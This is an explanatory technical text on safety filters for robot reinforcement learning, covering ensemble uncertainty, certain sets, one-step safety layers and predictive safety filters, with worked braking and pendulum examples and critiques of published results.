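The cost of training a neural network grows only in proportion to the number of recordings it passes through, so it can learn from millions. An ordinary network gives a single prediction with no error estimate, however, so researchers train several and compare them. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) describes the usual recipe. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for the next state. For a single quantity with recorded value y, training minimizes the average of

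½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

Raising σ² reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the first term. If a network's typical error in some region is 0.2 m/s, the loss there is lowest when σ² is 0.2² = 0.04, so the network learns how noisy the outcomes are.

Each network trains on its own sample of the recordings, drawn at random with replacement and equal in size to the original set. On average, a sample leaves out about 37% of the original recordings and repeats some of the others. The networks also start from different random weights. Their predictions are nearly the same where recordings are plentiful but tend to differ where recordings are sparse. Eisele and colleagues use seven networks.

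The variance that each network predicts is an estimate of process noise, and the differences between the networks' means are a sign of model uncertainty. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, combine E networks with formulas that become, for a single quantity,

v = [ (1/E) Σ 1/σₑ² ]⁻¹

m = v · (1/E) Σ μₑ/σₑ²

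d = (1/E) Σ (μₑ − m)².

Here μₑ and σₑ² are the outputs of network e, v is the noise variance, m is the combined prediction and d is the disagreement variance. The formulas come from sensor fusion, which combines readings from several instruments and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

With this weighting, a single network that underestimates the noise can dominate the combined prediction. If four networks predict a noise variance of 0.04 and the fifth predicts 0.0001, v falls to 0.0005 and the fifth network determines 99% of m. The theory therefore assumes that no network underestimates the noise. According to Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, suitable initial variances can enforce this.

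Many older methods do not separate v from d. To predict a future run, they pick one network at random at every step and draw the next state from its prediction. The spread of the predicted states then includes the disagreement, so a lack of data looks like randomness in the world. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a one-dimensional random walk, where runs predicted this way spread out much faster than real ones. With the disagreement removed, the predicted runs followed the real ones closely and were only slightly more spread out.

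### Two definitions of the certain set

The certain set contains the states and actions for which model uncertainty is low enough to rely on the model. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues define it for their safety filter, UPSi, by the share of noise in the total variance. For a single quantity, an action belongs to the set if

v / (v + d) ≥ ξ,

where ξ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The ratio is 1 if the networks agree perfectly and approaches 0 as they diverge.

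Suppose that five networks predict the vehicle's speed after one second of braking, each with a noise variance of 0.04. From 2 m/s, a speed with many recordings, they predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m/s. The disagreement variance is 0.004, so the ratio is 0.04/0.044 = 0.91. From 4 m/s, a speed with few recordings, they predict 2.2, 2.5, 3.0, 3.5 and 3.8 m/s. The disagreement variance is 0.356, so the ratio is 0.04/0.396 = 0.10. With ξ at 0.5, the filter allows the first action and rejects the second, although the combined prediction in both cases is that the vehicle slows by 1 m/s. The brakes may work well at 4 m/s, but the filter rejects the action because the recordings do not show that they do.

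For a state with many coordinates, UPSi averages the ratio over all of them, so the average can be high even when the ratio for one coordinate is very low. If the ratio is 0.99 for 11 of a drone's 12 coordinates and 0.01 for its vertical speed, the average is still 0.91, and the filter may allow an action when it cannot predict whether the drone will climb or fall. Applying the threshold to the smallest ratio would prevent this, but the filter would refuse more actions.

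Eisele and colleagues use a threshold on entropy instead, a measure from *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The program draws one possible next state from the ensemble. This draw mixes process noise with model error, so it leaves some doubt about which real next state corresponds to it. For a single quantity, the variance of this doubt is

r = vd / (v + d),

which is zero when the networks agree. The entropy expresses the doubt in bits. If the program rounds states to multiples of 0.01, it is about ½ log₂(2πe·r) + 6.6. Eisele and colleagues set the threshold by a rule based on the model's training data.

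The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions. The table compares them for the two braking actions and two other cases, with a minimum ratio of 0.5 and a maximum entropy of 5.5 bits.

| Case | v | d | Ratio | Entropy | Ratio test | Entropy test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking from 2 m/s | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.91 | 4.6 bits | allows | allows |
| Braking from 4 m/s | 0.04 | 0.356 | 0.10 | 6.3 bits | refuses | refuses |
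| Very noisy machine | 4 | 0.4 | 0.91 | 8.0 bits | allows | refuses |
| Very precise machine | 0.0004 | 0.0036 | 0.10 | 3.0 bits | refuses | allows |

The ratio measures how much the networks disagree relative to the noise. On the precise machine, the networks differ by about 0.06 m/s, which is harmless for most purposes, but the ratio test rejects the action because the noise is even smaller. The test allows the action on the noisy machine, although the networks differ by ten times as much there.

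Entropy depends on absolute size, which is closer to what matters for a collision, but the variance r can never exceed v, however far apart the predictions are. With v at 0.0004, the entropy stays below about 3.1 bits even if the networks' predictions differ by several metres per second, so a threshold of 5.5 bits would never reject anything. Basing the threshold on the model's own data adapts it to the machine as a whole, but the same threshold still has to apply to states with very different amounts of noise.

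### How optimization finds the model's errors

Training steers a policy toward the actions with the highest predicted reward. An action can have a high predicted reward because it is good or because the model overrates it. Researchers call the tendency to favor overrated actions model exploitation. Suppose 100 braking plans are equally good and the errors in their predicted rewards are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The plan with the highest prediction is then overrated by about 2.5 points on average. With 1,000 plans, the average rises to about 3.2 points, so searching more plans makes the highest prediction overstate the reward by more.

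A safety filter can exploit the model in the same way. When it rejects an action, it may search many replacements for one that the model predicts to be safe. If every replacement is dangerous, the search will settle on one that the model wrongly predicts to be safe. The filter's replacements must therefore also stay in the certain set.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express the problem as a bound:

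real return ≥ predicted return − C.

The return is the discounted sum of rewards. C grows with the number of steps the program predicts ahead and with the worst mismatch between the model and the environment in the region where the program uses the model. The mismatch is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the environment assign to any event. If the mismatch is at most ε at every step and there is no discounting, C is proportional to ε(1 + 2 + … + n) for n steps. This expression equals 55ε for 10 steps and 5,050ε for 100.

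A designer can keep C small by predicting only a few steps ahead. But a vehicle that is moving at 2 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² takes two seconds to stop, so a half-second forecast will often end before the collision. The designer can instead predict further ahead but use the model only inside the certain set, where ε should be small.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a similar cut-off on Reacher, a simulated arm that has to touch a target. The program ended an imagined run as soon as any two networks' predictions differed by more than a threshold. Without the cut-off, planning with the model gave worse results than the baseline policy. This supports the diagnosis of model exploitation, but the test covered only one simple task and measured performance rather than failures.

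### When the networks agree and are wrong

The certain set protects the robot only if the networks disagree wherever they are badly wrong. Suppose every recording shows the vehicle braking from less than 3 m/s, and that braking from higher speeds locks its wheels and makes it slide. All five networks may extend the same linear trend and predict that braking from 4 m/s will work normally. Their disagreement is then close to zero, so the ratio is close to 1 and the filter allows an action that leads to a crash. Different starting weights and data samples make such agreement less likely but do not rule it out.

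More data can make the problem harder to detect. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the term model inadequacy for errors that remain when a model of limited flexibility has the best possible parameters. If the true relationship is a curve and the networks can only fit straight lines, enough data will lead them all to the same best line. The error then remains after their disagreement has vanished, even in a world without randomness. A missing variable has much the same effect. If braking depends on whether the floor is wet but the state omits this, the networks will all predict an average of wet and dry braking.

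Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, found that a network trained to predict its own variance can reveal errors caused by limited capacity, because it learns a large variance where it cannot fit the data. They found that this signal complements those designed to detect errors from a lack of data, and suggest using both.

Under the ratio test, the same signal counts in favor of allowing an action. Suppose the true noise variance is 0.04, but an inflexible model makes additional errors with a variance of 1. Each network then learns a variance of about 1.04. With the disagreement variance of 0.356 from before, the ratio is 0.74 instead of 0.10, and the filter allows the action. The larger v still offers some protection, because it widens the forecast and so keeps the vehicle farther from the wall.

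Calibration can correct an error estimate that is too small or too large on average. An engineer sets some recordings aside during training, then counts how often their true outcomes fall inside the model's 95% intervals. If this happens only 80% of the time and the errors are normally distributed, the intervals need to be about 1.5 times as wide.

The correction applies to states like those in the recordings set aside. Suppose 90% of these recordings show slow driving, where the interval always contains the outcome, and 10% show fast driving, where it contains the outcome half the time. Overall, the interval contains the outcome 95% of the time, so the model appears well calibrated. If the policy then learns to drive fast because that earns more reward, half of its outcomes will fall outside the interval. Calibration also cannot fix the locked wheels, because no recording shows them and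 a disagreement of zero stays zero when multiplied by any factor.

### How well disagreement tracks error

Both definitions of the certain set rest on the assumption that the combined prediction is unbiased inside the set. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues say this typically holds if the networks are flexible enough. To check it, a researcher needs the true outcomes, which are easiest to get in a simulator.

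*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* maps an ensemble's disagreement and its true mismatch with the environment over a range of states and actions. Both are low near the training data and high away from it. The maps are good evidence that disagreement is informative, but they do not measure how often a filter would be misled.

Eisele and colleagues ran a more demanding test on a simulated cart-pole. They tested the models from the first five rounds of one training run on two slices of the four-dimensional state space, each with a grid of 81 by 81 states. In every state they applied the same 32 random actions to the simulator and the model, giving about 420,000 comparisons for each model. Every state-action pair inside the certain set had a prediction error below 0.01. The region with accurate predictions was considerably larger than the certain set, so the threshold was conservative.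 The certain set grew as data accumulated.

The slices leave out most of the state space. One varies the cart's position and speed while the pole stands upright and still, and the other varies the pole's angle and angular speed while the cart is stationary at the centre. Neither includes states in which the pole leans while the cart moves quickly, which occur when the cart is moving quickly to a goal. For the two-legged walker, whose state has 17 dimensions, a grid of the same density would have about 3 × 10³² points, too many to check its certain set this way. The test also covers only a single step. An error of 0.01 radians in the same direction at each of 50 steps would add up to 0.5 radians, more than the 0.42 at which the task counts the pole as fallen.

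It is also unclear which measure of disagreement to use. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists several, including the largest noise variance that any network predicts and the total variance of the ensemble, and cites a 2022 comparison in which no measure was best in every environment. Both of these measures mix process noise with model uncertainty, so they would mark a noisy but well-recorded state as unknown. Newer measures separate the two, but most of the evidence for them comes from the RWTH Aachen University laboratory that developed them. Tests by other groups, on machines that often make contact with their surroundings, would be more convincing.

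### What the robot needs before its first trial

If a humanoid's recordings show only standing and walking, its model has no example of a fall. Eisele and colleagues deal with this in two ways. First, they define failure by the robot's state. The walker fails if its torso tilts by more than 0.9 radians or its height leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The program can apply this definition to a predicted state even if no recording contains a fall. Second, when they train their safety filter, Dyna-SAuR, they also treat leaving the certain set as a failure, so the robot avoids unfamiliar states whether or not they are dangerous.

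This approach does not work unless someone can define failure in terms of the state. A program whose only input is camera images of a milk carton has no coordinate for "broken" and has to learn from examples what a broken carton looks like. The approach also leaves the robot with nothing to do if the first model's predictions are all uncertain. Every method therefore requires something beforehand, as the table shows.

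| Needed beforehand | Example | What it provides | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilizing controller | Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues | Recordings from a region where the robot can stay indefinitely | Someone has to design a controller that copes with all the noise |
| Recordings and a definition of failure | Eisele and colleagues | A first model that is accurate in some region | The recordings must include a wide variety of actions |
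| Simulator | Yang and colleagues | Falls and collisions that do no damage | Contacts are hard to simulate accurately |
| Demonstrations that include failures | Thananjeyan and colleagues | Examples from which to learn what a failure looks like | Someone has to stage the failures |
| Cautious policy | Wendl and colleagues | A fallback from the first trial onward | The policy must already be safe |

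UPSi places strong requirements on its controller. The controller must keep the robot within some region around its starting states despite any noise up to a fixed limit, and the data recorded while it runs must make the model certain throughout that region. An engineer can probably design such a controller for a hovering drone with standard methods, but for a humanoid that people may push, having one would already solve much of the problem.

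*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* describes building an accurate simulator as laborious, and sometimes impossible when a task involves many contacts. A cautious policy obtained from a simulator, like the one for Wendl and colleagues' race car, inherits the simulator's errors.

Dyna-SAuR seems to require the least, since it needs no controller once the recordings exist, but it needs many recordings. Eisele and colleagues used 30,000 interactions for the cart-pole and 4 million for the walker, which is 100 times as many as the walker then makes in each round of restricted learning. The number of motors explains much of the difference between the cart-pole and the walker. The filter needs data on the effects of a wide range of actions in each state, and with five settings per motor, one motor allows 5 actions while six allow 15,625.

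To cover these actions, Eisele and colleagues added random variation to a balancing controller for the cart-pole and to a partly trained policy for the walker, and replaced every second action with a completely random one. They imposed no safety constraints at this stage and started counting failures only afterwards. On a real robot with 100 control steps per second, 4 million interactions would take 11 hours, and a walker that received random commands half the time would presumably fall often.

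Learning a good model does not always take so long. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* reports that the Mini Wheelbot, a small unicycle robot, learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller. But this result is about racing performance, and a filter needs accurate predictions for actions that a good racing policy would never take.

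Eisele and colleagues say that logged data from any policy could replace their recordings. Many machines already keep logs, but logs from ordinary operation may lack the actions that matter most. For example, logs from a careful driver who always brakes gently contain no hard braking. The model's predictions for hard braking will then be uncertain, so the filter will block it in an emergency, when it is the only action that can prevent a crash.

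## Checking a proposed action before the robot executes it

If a robot receives 50 commands a second, its safety filter has 20 milliseconds to check each one and, if necessary, replace it. The filters that need the least computation predict only one step ahead. Predicting further ahead reveals dangers that a one-step prediction misses, but it takes longer to compute and relies more heavily on the model.

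### Looking one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a one-step check that they call a safety layer. They had robots and the cooling systems of data centres in mind. Each constraint concerns a safety signal, a measured quantity such as a temperature that must stay below a limit C. Instead of a full dynamics model, they learn only how the action changes this signal:

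c(next) ≈ c + g·a.

Here c is the signal now, a lists the components of the action, and g lists the signal's sensitivity to each of them. A small neural network computes g from the current state. The prediction is linear in the action, so finding the nearest permitted action takes only a few operations:

a* = a − λg, where λ = max{0, (c + g·a − C) / (g·g)}.

Suppose the signal is 0.8, the limit is 1.0, the sensitivity is 0.5 and the policy proposes the action 0.9. The predicted signal is 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.25, which is 0.25 above the limit. λ is therefore 0.25/0.5² = 1, the corrected action is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and the predicted signal falls to 1.0. With two motors that have sensitivities of 0.4 and 0.3 and the same excess of 0.25, λ is 0.25/(0.4² + 0.3²), which is again 1. The layer subtracts 0.4 from the first command and 0.3 from the second, so the motor with more influence on the signal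 gets the larger correction.

The formula is exact only if at most one constraint requires a correction. Near a corner, a correction for one wall could push the robot toward the other. Dalal and colleagues did not see this problem in their tests. Where it might occur, they suggest using the distance to the nearest wall as a single signal. The formula also does not account for the motors' limits. If the signal in the example were 1.6 instead of 0.8, the corrected action would be −1.2, which the motor could not execute if it only accepts commands between −1 and 1.

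Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball, and in the other two it fires the thrusters of a spaceship between walls. For each task, a network with 10 hidden neurons learned the sensitivities from 1,000 episodes of random actions. They then repeated the training 10 times per task and found no violations in evaluation episodes. With the same learning algorithm but no layer, the agent often broke the constraints, even when it was penalized for approaching the walls. It never learned the spaceship tasks, because collisions kept ending its episodes before it reached the target.

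These results date from 2018 and come from simple tasks, but they showed that a check that takes very little computation can make learning safer and faster. The count excludes the random episodes used to train the network, some of which presumably ended at a wall. Dalal and colleagues also noticed that recordings in which the agent held one random action for a whole episode gave more accurate sensitivities but a worse safety layer, so a low average prediction error is a poor guide to how well a filter will work.

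### Why one step is not enough

The ball is an easy case because the agent can reverse its velocity at once, which the braking vehicle can't do. Suppose the vehicle is moving at 2 m/s and is 1.5 m from the wall, already too close to stop. Every 0.1 s, a filter checks only that the vehicle will not touch the wall in the next step. The filter lets the vehicle hold its speed, since it will still be 1.3 m away after one step, and approves the same action six more times, until the vehicle is 0.1 m from the wall. Staying clear of the wall for one more step would then require braking at 20 m/s², 20 times as hard as the vehicle can. Even under full braking from that point, it hits the wall at 1.95 m/s.

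Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that an action can have effects far in the future, but argue that some slack in the limits can account for inertia in physical systems. They kept the spaceship 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide. The slack a vehicle needs grows with the square of its speed, from 5 mm at 0.1 m/s to 2 m at 2 m/s and 8 m at 4 m/s. A fixed slack has to cover the top speed, so a vehicle that can reach 2 m/s must always stay 2 m from the wall, even when it is moving slowly toward a loading bay.

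### A plan that ends somewhere safe

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, instead check whether the robot could still get to safety after the proposed action. Their predictive safety filter (journal version 2021) searches for a plan of N actions u₀, …, uₙ₋₁ and the corresponding states x₀, …, xₙ. The plan has to solve the following problem.

| Line of the problem | Meaning |
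|---|---|
| Minimize the distance between u₀ and a | The plan's first action is as close as possible to the proposed action a |
| x₀ = current state | The plan starts where the robot is |
| xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) | Each state follows from the previous one according to the dynamics model f |
| xᵢ satisfies the state constraints | The plan never enters the failure set |
| uᵢ satisfies the input constraints | The motors can carry out every action |
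| (xᵢ, uᵢ) is in the certain set | The plan uses the model only where it is reliable |
| xₙ is in the terminal safe set | The plan ends where a known controller can keep the robot safe indefinitely |

If the proposed action can begin such a plan, then u₀ equals a and the filter leaves the action unchanged. The robot executes only u₀, and at the next step the filter solves the problem again from the new state. The rest of the plan is for emergencies, so it doesn't have to be comfortable or efficient. The proposed action can come from any source, and Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest that the same filter could override a student driver's actions.

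For the vehicle, the terminal safe set contains every state in which it stands still short of the wall, and the known controller keeps the brakes on. Suppose the plan has 30 steps of 0.1 s. At 2.3 m from the wall and 2 m/s, the policy proposes holding the speed. This would take the vehicle to 2.1 m, where full braking could still stop it with 0.1 m to spare, so the filter allows the action. At 2.1 m the policy proposes holding the speed again, but from 1.9 m the vehicle could no longer stop in time. The filter instead brakes at about 0.49 m/s², the closest action to the proposed one that can begin a safe plan. After that step, only full braking can stop the vehicle before the wall, so the filter applies it. The vehicle therefore never enters the state at 1.5 m in which a collision is unavoidable.

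Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes, for every state, whether the robot can stay safe from there, which is why its grids become so large. The predictive filter checks only the robot's current state, so for a drone with four commands and a 20-step plan, the solver chooses 80 numbers instead of filling 10²⁰ grid cells. However, the problem is generally not convex, so the solver may fail to find a safe plan even when one exists.

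### Why the previous plan is a backup

Suppose for now that the model is exact and that the filter finds a plan at the start. After the robot executes the first action, it is in the next state of the plan, and the remaining N − 1 actions still satisfy every constraint and end in the terminal safe set. If the filter finds no new plan, the robot can continue with the old one. If later searches also fail, it can follow the old plan until it reaches the terminal safe set, where the known controller takes over. Whenever the filter finds a new N-step plan, that plan becomes the backup.

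By induction, the robot is safe at every step, because it is always following a checked plan or the known controller. This argument does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it applies to an untrained policy and to one that changes after every step. That makes the filter suitable for use during training. If the solver misses a valid plan, the filter intervenes unnecessarily, but the robot stays safe.

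There may be no new plan even though the old one is still good. In Wabersich and Zeilinger's pendulum example, the terminal safe set covers all angles within 30° of hanging straight down and all speeds up to 30° per second, with the motor off. A pendulum at 30° that is swinging outward at 30° per second will reach nearly 31°, which is outside the set but far from the 60° limit on that side. The definition allows this because it requires only that the robot stay safe after reaching the set.

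Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, use a stricter version in which the known controller also keeps the robot inside the terminal safe set. The filter can then make another full-length plan by adding one action of the known controller to the remaining N − 1 actions. So if the problem has a solution once, it has one at every later step, a property called recursive feasibility.

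With a learned model the robot arrives near the planned state but not exactly at it, and the rest of the old plan may now break a constraint. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore leave a margin that grows along the plan. After i steps, the plan may use only a fraction 1 − εᵢ of each limit, where

εᵢ = ε(1 + r + r² + … + rⁱ⁻¹).

The designer chooses ε. The number r, which is less than 1, measures how quickly feedback can bring the robot back toward a planned path. When an old plan becomes one step shorter, each of its remaining states gets a slightly looser limit, which leaves room for the model's latest error.

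Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that for every ε there is a tolerable model error ê. If the filter finds a plan at the start and the model's error estimate holds at every step with probability at least p, then the robot stays safe for all time with probability at least p. The formula for ê contains constants that an engineer can rarely calculate for a learned model, so they suggest simulating many plausible models and reducing ê until no simulated run breaks a constraint. The guarantee then depends on which models were sampled. The theorem also assumes deterministic dynamics, so it does not cover noise that accumulates along the plan.

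### A pendulum that must not overshoot

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to swing from hanging to upright, at 180°, without passing 185° on one side or 60° on the other. Its motor was too weak to hold it horizontal. Each plan covered one second, in 20 steps of 0.05 s. As the pendulum approached the top, the filter always needed a plan that would bring it back down to the terminal safe set within that second. By the 20th step the margin was 38%, which reduced the terminal safe set from ±30° to about ±19°.

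The initial data covered only positions near the bottom. The program updated the model after each 3.5-second episode. The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of experience, without breaking a constraint. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same policy broke the constraints.

The example tests the filter more than the learning, because the policy had only one adjustable parameter, which set when the motor switched from full power in one direction to full power in the other. Eight safe episodes are also weak evidence, because even if they were independent, they would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% per episode.

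The model's error estimate was also questionable, though the margins were evidently wide enough in this case. The model represented the dynamics as a weighted sum of powers of the angle, speed and motor torque, and learned a probability distribution over the weights. Gravity acts on a pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, which such a sum can only approximate. Schoellig and colleagues warn that models of this type become overconfident when the chosen terms do not fit the true dynamics.

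### When no plan exists

An unexpected push can invalidate both the new plan and the old one. Suppose the vehicle is 2.1 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s, and a bump from behind raises its speed to 2.1 m/s. It now needs 2.2 m to stop, so the optimization problem has no solution and the solver returns no action, even though the robot urgently needs one.

Engineers commonly respond by softening the constraints. The filter allows each planned state to exceed its limit by some amount, called the slack, and first finds the plan with the least total slack. It then picks the action closest to the proposed one that needs no more slack than that plan. With this change, the problem always has a solution. For the vehicle, the solution is full braking, which cannot prevent the collision but reduces the impact speed to about 0.46 m/s.

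Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) point out that simply softening the constraints does not guarantee a return to safety. Suppose the best plan exceeds a limit by 0.3 at its fifth step. One step later, the same plan exceeds the limit by 0.3 at its fourth step, and the total slack is unchanged. The optimization problem does not require the violation to shrink, so the robot might stay outside its limits indefinitely.

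They solve this by tightening the limits slightly more at each later step of the plan. With an extra 0.005 per step, the violation in the example counts as 0.3 + 5 × 0.005 = 0.325. One step later, the same state is the fourth in the plan and the violation counts as 0.32. The total therefore falls at every step, even if the robot continues with its old plan.

If the plan ends outside the terminal safe set, the filter adds a penalty based on a control barrier function, whose value some action can always reduce. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the minimum sum of slack and penalty is also a control barrier function, on a region larger than the original safe set. The robot returns toward safety from anywhere in this region if the model is exact and no further disturbance occurs.

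In one of their simulations, a car has to stay within 2 m of the centre line while driving at about 5 m/s, using plans of 50 steps of 0.05 s each. The car started outside its limits, at the extreme points of the recovery region, and returned to the safe set in every simulation shown. The method suits limits like these, which a car can exceed briefly without harm. It is less useful if the limit is a wall, because exceeding it even briefly means a crash.

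The minimum total also measures how dangerous a state is, and it varies continuously from state to state. An engineer could train a neural network in advance to estimate it, then check only that the next action reduces the estimate or keeps it at zero. This would be as quick as a one-step check but would also account for what happens further in the future. The guarantee would depend on the network's accuracy.

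### Short plans and small safe sets

The robot can only enter states from which it can reach the terminal safe set within N steps. If the vehicle's plans have 20 steps of 0.1 s, they allow two seconds of braking, just enough to stop from 2 m/s. Holding that speed for one step before braking would take 21 steps, so the filter would prevent the vehicle from cruising at 2 m/s even in an empty hall, 100 m from the nearest wall.

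A larger terminal safe set would relax this limit. If the engineer could show that every state with a speed below 1 m/s and at least 0.5 m of free space was safe, the plans would need to cover only the braking from 2 to 1 m/s. But the predictive filter was meant to avoid the need to find such large sets. Standing still is an obvious terminal safe set for a walking robot, but the robot may need several steps to stop, and the plan has to include them all.

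### One plan for several models

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) presents X-MPSC, which combines the predictive filter with an ensemble of five neural networks and lets the terminal safe set grow during learning. From each network's predictions, the filter computes a sequence of ellipsoids that should contain the robot's future states. A single series of planned actions must keep the ellipsoids of all five networks within the constraints and bring them all into the terminal safe set.

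Suppose five networks estimate the vehicle's braking power at 0.8, 0.95, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.2 m/s². At 2 m/s, a filter using the average of 1.0 m/s² would start full braking 2 m from the wall, whereas X-MPSC would start it at 2.5 m. If a sixth network wrongly estimated 0.5 m/s², the distance would rise to 4 m. Adding networks makes the filter safer and more conservative. Gronauer and colleagues found fewer violations with larger ensembles, but they warn that one deviating network can reduce the robot's performance.

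Each task began with 8,000 recordings from a simple safe controller, less than three minutes of data at 50 a second. The recordings did not need to contain failures. At first, the terminal safe set is the region spanned by the robot's starting states. Later it becomes the convex hull (the smallest region without holes or dents) containing all the states from which the filter has found a plan.

Expanding the set this way is risky because it assumes that every state between recoverable states is also recoverable. The filter also adds states based on its own predictions, so an error in the networks can enlarge the terminal safe set and undermine all later plans. Gronauer and colleagues reduce this risk by using an older version of the hull, typically from 10 or 20 training epochs earlier. A longer delay led to fewer violations but lower rewards.

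X-MPSC was tested in simulation on a pendulum, a cart-pole, a two-joint arm and a drone with a 12-dimensional state, with each experiment repeated five times. It caused far fewer violations than five other methods, except on the drone, where the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues did comparably well. Adding a rough physical model to the networks, with parameters that were 20% wrong, reduced violations by about another factor of ten, with none on the pendulum and almost none on the drone, so even a poor physical model seems worth including.

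X-MPSC has the same induction argument as the original filter, so in theory there should have been no violations. The argument assumes that the networks' ellipsoids always contain the robot's true path, which Gronauer and colleagues call a very strong assumption because the networks are accurate only near their training data. The cart-pole was especially difficult because its upright position is unstable and the growing terminal safe set soon reached states from which the controller could not yet recover.

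In most tasks the search for a plan failed in at most 2% of time steps, but for the arm the failure rate reached about 39%. At 50 steps a second, a 2% failure rate is one failed search per second. When a search fails, the filter reuses its previous plan, but one failure often led to several more. After N failures in a row, X-MPSC softens the constraints. In the pendulum task, longer plans sped up learning but also caused more violations, probably because they let the pendulum move farther from familiar states. A longer plan makes a filter safer only if the filter's predictions stay accurate to the end of the plan.

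### The time available for a decision

Gronauer and colleagues timed their solver on the pendulum, the smallest of their tasks, using one core of a laptop-class processor. Unless the table shows otherwise, the plan had five steps and the ensemble had five networks with 20 neurons per layer.

| Quantity varied | Low setting | Medium setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the plan | 3 steps: 0.12 s | 5 steps: 0.68 s | 12 steps: 14.9 s |
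| Networks in the ensemble | 1 network: 0.09 s | 5 networks: 0.87 s | 10 networks: 1.9 s |
| Neurons per layer | 20 neurons: 0.61 s | 60 neurons: 5.4 s | 180 neurons: 72 s |

A controller that runs 50 times a second has 0.02 s per step, so even the standard setting was 30 to 45 times too slow. A simulation can pause while the solver runs, but a real robot keeps moving. The solver started from scratch each time, and starting from the previous plan would probably have saved some time. Gronauer and colleagues limited their networks to 20 neurons per layer and their drone plans to 4 or 5 steps. At 50 steps a second, those plans cover at most a tenth of a second.

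In theory, the predictive filter's computing time grows with the cube of the plan's length and with the cube of the total number of state variables, action components and constraints. The pendulum has two state variables and one action component, while the drone has 12 and four. With proportionally more constraints and a plan of the same length, the drone would take about 150 times as long per decision. The filter thus avoids the exponential growth of grids, but it can still be too slow in high dimensions.

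Slow filters also lengthen training in simulation. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) reports that in simple simulations, training steps without a filter ran five times as fast as those with one. In a more detailed drone simulator, the difference was only 13%.

A filter that solves one small quadratic program per command can be much faster. In *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026), a human operator guides a humanoid's tool toward a switch while a filter keeps the tool away from other switches. The solver took 0.5 ms on average and at most 2.5 ms. The complete cycle, including sending the command, took under 6 ms on average but 22.2 ms at worst, which is longer than the 20 ms between commands. The robot can stop and hold its position, but the software cannot resume automatically, so a person has to intervene.

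Engineers can also let a slow planner run in the background. *Shield-Loco* (2026) uses a predictive filter to choose where a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot puts its feet. On an external computer, a six-step plan takes about 200 ms and an eight-step plan about 400 ms, while a learned walking policy follows the latest targets 50 times a second. The robot stays balanced while it waits, and the longer plans let the filter intervene less aggressively. However, each plan is based on slightly old information. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s travels 0.8 m in 400 ms, so its filter would have to start each plan from the vehicle's predicted position when the solver finishes.

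*Layered Safety* (2026) tested the trade-off by rolling balls at a Go2 at up to 1.5 m/s. A predictive filter alone sometimes failed because it updated too slowly. A fast filter without a long forecast failed because it reacted too late and its model ignored the limits on the robot's commands. Using the predictive filter to plan and the fast filter to correct its output gave the highest success rate in every experiment.

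*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) used a similar arrangement on a wheeled robot. A planner ran 20 times a second, and a filter trained in advance corrected its commands 200 times a second. The robot completed all ten obstacle courses with either of two such filters, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence.

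### Predictive filters on hardware

Most tests on real robots have used models that engineers derived or fitted beforehand, and many apply the model only to the robot's overall motion. In *Geometry-Aware Predictive Safety Filters on Humanoids* (2025), an operator steered a Unitree G1 humanoid through a cluttered area for 100 seconds. The filter planned the motion of the robot's outline on the floor, and a separate learned controller moved the legs. When a gap was too narrow for the robot's shoulders, the filter turned the robot sideways to fit through. A one-step filter would probably have stopped at the gap. The robot's outline stayed within the safe area throughout, but the filter could not have predicted a stumble because its plans did not include the legs.

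An arm with seven joints is harder to simplify in this way. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes tests of a controller on a real arm carrying 6.8 kg. The controller planned 20 times a second, with a limit of 0.04 s on each calculation, and used a function that estimates the safety of the states in its plan. It kept the arm safe in 80% of trials, compared with 30% for ordinary predictive control and 40% for a separate safety filter. The other 20% of trials failed even though the arm was moving slowly and its model was nearly correct.

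*Safe multi-agent motion planning under uncertainty for drones using filtered reinforcement learning* (2023) combined learned policies with a filter that solves an optimization problem at every control step. Training took 10 million steps, or about 11 hours, for each goal, and the policies then ran on small Crazyflie drones. The filter allowed for errors in the measured positions, but the designers chose the size of those errors and added artificial noise to match.

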